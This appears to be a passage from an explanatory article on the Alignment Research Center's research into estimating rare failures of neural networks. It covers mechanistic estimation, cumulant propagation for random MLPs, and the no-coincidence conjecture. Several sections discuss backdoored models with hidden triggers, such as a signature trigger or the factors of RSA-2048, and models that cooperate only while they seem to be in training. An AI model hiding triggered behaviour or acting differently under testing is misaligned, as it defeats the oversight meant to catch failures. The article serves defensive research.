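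A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game easily, because *f*\* differs from *f* on one input in 2ⁿ, while the VC dimension of polynomial-size programs is at most polynomial. Even with white-box access, an efficient defender can fail as the black-box tester did with the keyed version of the small system, because it has all the necessary information and lacks only the computing power to use it.

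Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it more plausible that training would produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. Their game also differs from the case they worry about most, a network that learns to cooperate only while it seems to be in training. The triggers of such a network aren't random, so a defence that depends on random triggers may not work against it. But the developer would have a complete record of the training, which might help in the same way as the original key in the obfuscation example, which lets anyone who has it recompute the right answer and recognise the trigger.

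### Estimating a failure rate without seeing a failure

ARC's main project is more ambitious than judging single inputs. ARC is trying to calculate from a system's internals how often the system will fail, even when failures are too rare to turn up in any feasible number of tests.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and that each condition holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

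$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Direct testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to produce one case. A tester who knows about the three conditions can measure each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 × 10⁶ samples.

The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that the other two conditions hold in one of every 1,000 cases where the first does. The true probability is then one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would include only about three cases of the first condition, so they would almost certainly miss the connection. The tester has to establish independence from the system's structure, for instance by showing that the three conditions depend on separate, unrelated parts of the input.

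ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the system and does not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Nobody has a full definition, but *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with square roots. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the 20 numbers √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

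The digit for √101 is 5. Someone who treated it as a representative sample would estimate the sum as 20 × 5 = 100. A mechanistic estimator replaces only the digit it has calculated, so it estimates 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. It reaches the true sum, 78, after calculating all 20 digits. The estimator treats the parts of a problem as independent until it has an argument that they are connected.

Some estimates of this kind are infeasible to compute. Christiano and colleagues studied linear estimators for products of correlated variables that follow bell curves, where the estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with certain simple quantities. They proved that computing such an estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

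### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several ways to estimate low probabilities on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton gave the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

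Wu and Hilton chose tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs of the model, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536. With so few runs, simple counting would nearly always give zero.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues had done with the falling robots, and drew more of the inputs that make the chosen token more likely. They found those inputs using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's score for the token. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals.

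The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rarer ones. One version splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines the first part of every state with the second part of every other. From 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, enough in principle to include an event that happens once in a billion runs. The estimate will be wrong if the parts are uncorrelated but still dependent.

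Importance sampling generally gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than simple sampling. Wu and Hilton still want to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, which is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. A signature trigger would probably defeat both approaches, since no efficient search would find a signed input, and the final internal values on unsigned inputs could be identical to those of a model without the backdoor.

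### Calculating averages for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, without running it. Each layer of an MLP multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. In most of the experiments, that function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the network's inputs followed bell curves.

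For a single neuron, the calculation takes one line. If the number going into a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average number coming out is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399.$$

Averaging 100 random samples would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.06.

Deeper in the network, the values are no longer independent and no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore use a method called cumulant propagation, which passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from bell curves. At each layer, the method computes the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights, ignoring nearly all of those above a chosen order *K*. In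 the experiments, the mean squared error for wide networks with *n* neurons per layer shrank in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, as the theory predicts.

Higher orders soon take up a lot of space. With 256 neurons, a full table of third-order cumulants has nearly 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form of the highest-order table that reduces the running time by a factor of about *n*. To reach a typical error of ε, the times are then, up to constant factors,

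$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for sampling}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for cumulant propagation}.$$

The proof holds on average over random weights when the network has a fixed number of layers, the error ε is at most about 1/*n*, and polynomials replace ReLU.

Wu and colleagues then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions with *K* = 4 did worse than sampling. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

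The method did especially well on rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, it estimated how often a value would exceed 3, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. When this happened for only about one in 570,000 inputs, the method's typical error was under 30%. A set of 5,695 samples would have had only about a 1% chance of containing even one such input.

So far, these results apply only to untrained networks. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so a bell curve is a good first approximation of its distribution. Training can create dependencies that low-order cumulants miss. For example, if 20 bits are fair coin tosses and a twenty-first is their parity, any 20 of the 21 are independent, so a summary that covers at most 20 values at a time would not show the dependence.

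Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values. The Alignment Research Center expects that trained networks will require some kind of advice about which higher-order connections matter, and that this advice will change with every training step.

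### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that a tester who uses a program's structure can always do at least as well as one who samples its outputs, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Suppose a program takes 100 bits, and a rough calculation suggests it will output 1 on half of its inputs, but it does so on only 49%. A tester would need about 10,000 random runs to notice the difference. According to ARC, a difference too large to be luck must have a cause in the program's structure. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. A tester who knows this can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average with about a tenth of the runs.

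To state the principle, write *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) for the output of a system with weights θ, where *x* is a random input and *c* sets the question that the tester wants to answer. The principle claims that for every type of system there is a mechanistic estimator *G*, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x(M_\theta(c,x))\bigr].$$

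The right side is the average squared error of a sampler who runs the system 1/ε² times for each question, and *G* may take about as long as those runs. The question *c* is random because otherwise π could contain just the answer, without explaining anything.

Sampling may be close to the best method for some systems. If a program's average depends on 1,024 effectively random answers and the tester has time to compute only half of them, no explanation of the program can predict the others. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure.

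An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it, so a stronger version of the principle is that a second program can watch the training and build the explanation π in about the same time as the training takes. If so, producing the explanation would roughly double the total computing time.

The principle is not yet precise enough to prove, because it relies on the undefined term "mechanistic". The evidence for it consists of particular cases, the most developed being wide random MLPs. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center also reported methods for several other problems with random components, such as estimating what fraction of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear constraints. It reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

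### Does every outrageous coincidence have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the idea that a sufficiently unlikely mathematical fact always has an explanation and turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits map strings of 3*n* bits to strings of 3*n* bits, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

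If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,000 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros, and the chance of there being none would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. So if a circuit has property *P*, either that is a nearly impossible accident or something in the circuit's design prevents such outputs.

The conjecture claims that there is always a short explanation of this kind. More exactly, some polynomial-time verifier *V* receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, and has two properties:

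- For every *C* with property *P*, there is a π of polynomial length that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

The verifier may make mistakes, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. Requiring a proof in every case would make the conjecture much less plausible, because most complexity theorists doubt that a short proof always exists when a search has no solution.

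Jacob Hilton says the conjecture is not meant to cover small coincidences. Ten bits can encode about 1,000 different statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. He also thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property *P* turned out not to be an outrageous coincidence for random circuits, though he considers that very unlikely. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

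In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that ARC believed the general no-coincidence principle but had still not proved it. His overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives his personal view. He writes that researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of how to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

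### Could this work for a large trained system?

Winer describes the plan that these ideas are supposed to make possible. A developer would monitor training, record new structure as it appears in the weights, use the record to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. The developer would not need to observe any failures. If the estimate is good, training on it might teach the model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data, which ordinary training can't do.

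ARC proposes to deal with obfuscation by monitoring training. If no efficient method may be able to find the structure in a network's finished weights, the developer has to record that structure as training creates it. The estimate is then only as good as the record. An outside evaluator who has only the finished network can't use this method, and one who receives saved checkpoints would still have to trust that they came from the real training run.

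David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has argued that the plan faces obstacles at several points. One is that a language model learns many facts that have no deeper explanation. "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text because of who became president, and no analysis of the network could derive that from first principles. A program that looks for explanations must therefore treat some regularities as given. If it treats too many this way, it may also include the one that causes the dangerous behaviour, but if it has to explain them all, it may never finish.

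An accurate estimate can also leave a danger undetected. Christiano's imaginary model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A perfect estimator would put the probability of misbehaviour on ordinary inputs at practically zero. That estimate would stop being relevant as soon as somebody published the factors, because inputs could then contain them. Better estimates let a tester measure failures that are too rare to sample, but they don't correct for differences between the inputs assumed in the calculation and those the model receives in use.

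ARC also hopes to detect cases in which a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, which might catch such a trigger when it appears. Winer calls this part of the plan optional and admits he can't explain how it would work.

The plan also needs a mathematical description of real inputs, which is much harder to obtain for users' questions than for the bell curves in the experiments. Winer is willing to learn that description from samples because, he argues, training may have shaped a model to fool its testers, but nothing has optimised the world's data to do so. His argument is reasonable for questions that people write, but agents increasingly work with text that other models produced, and an attacker can choose inputs deliberately. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data so far, and even less recently on deciding what behaviour a model should be trained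 towards.
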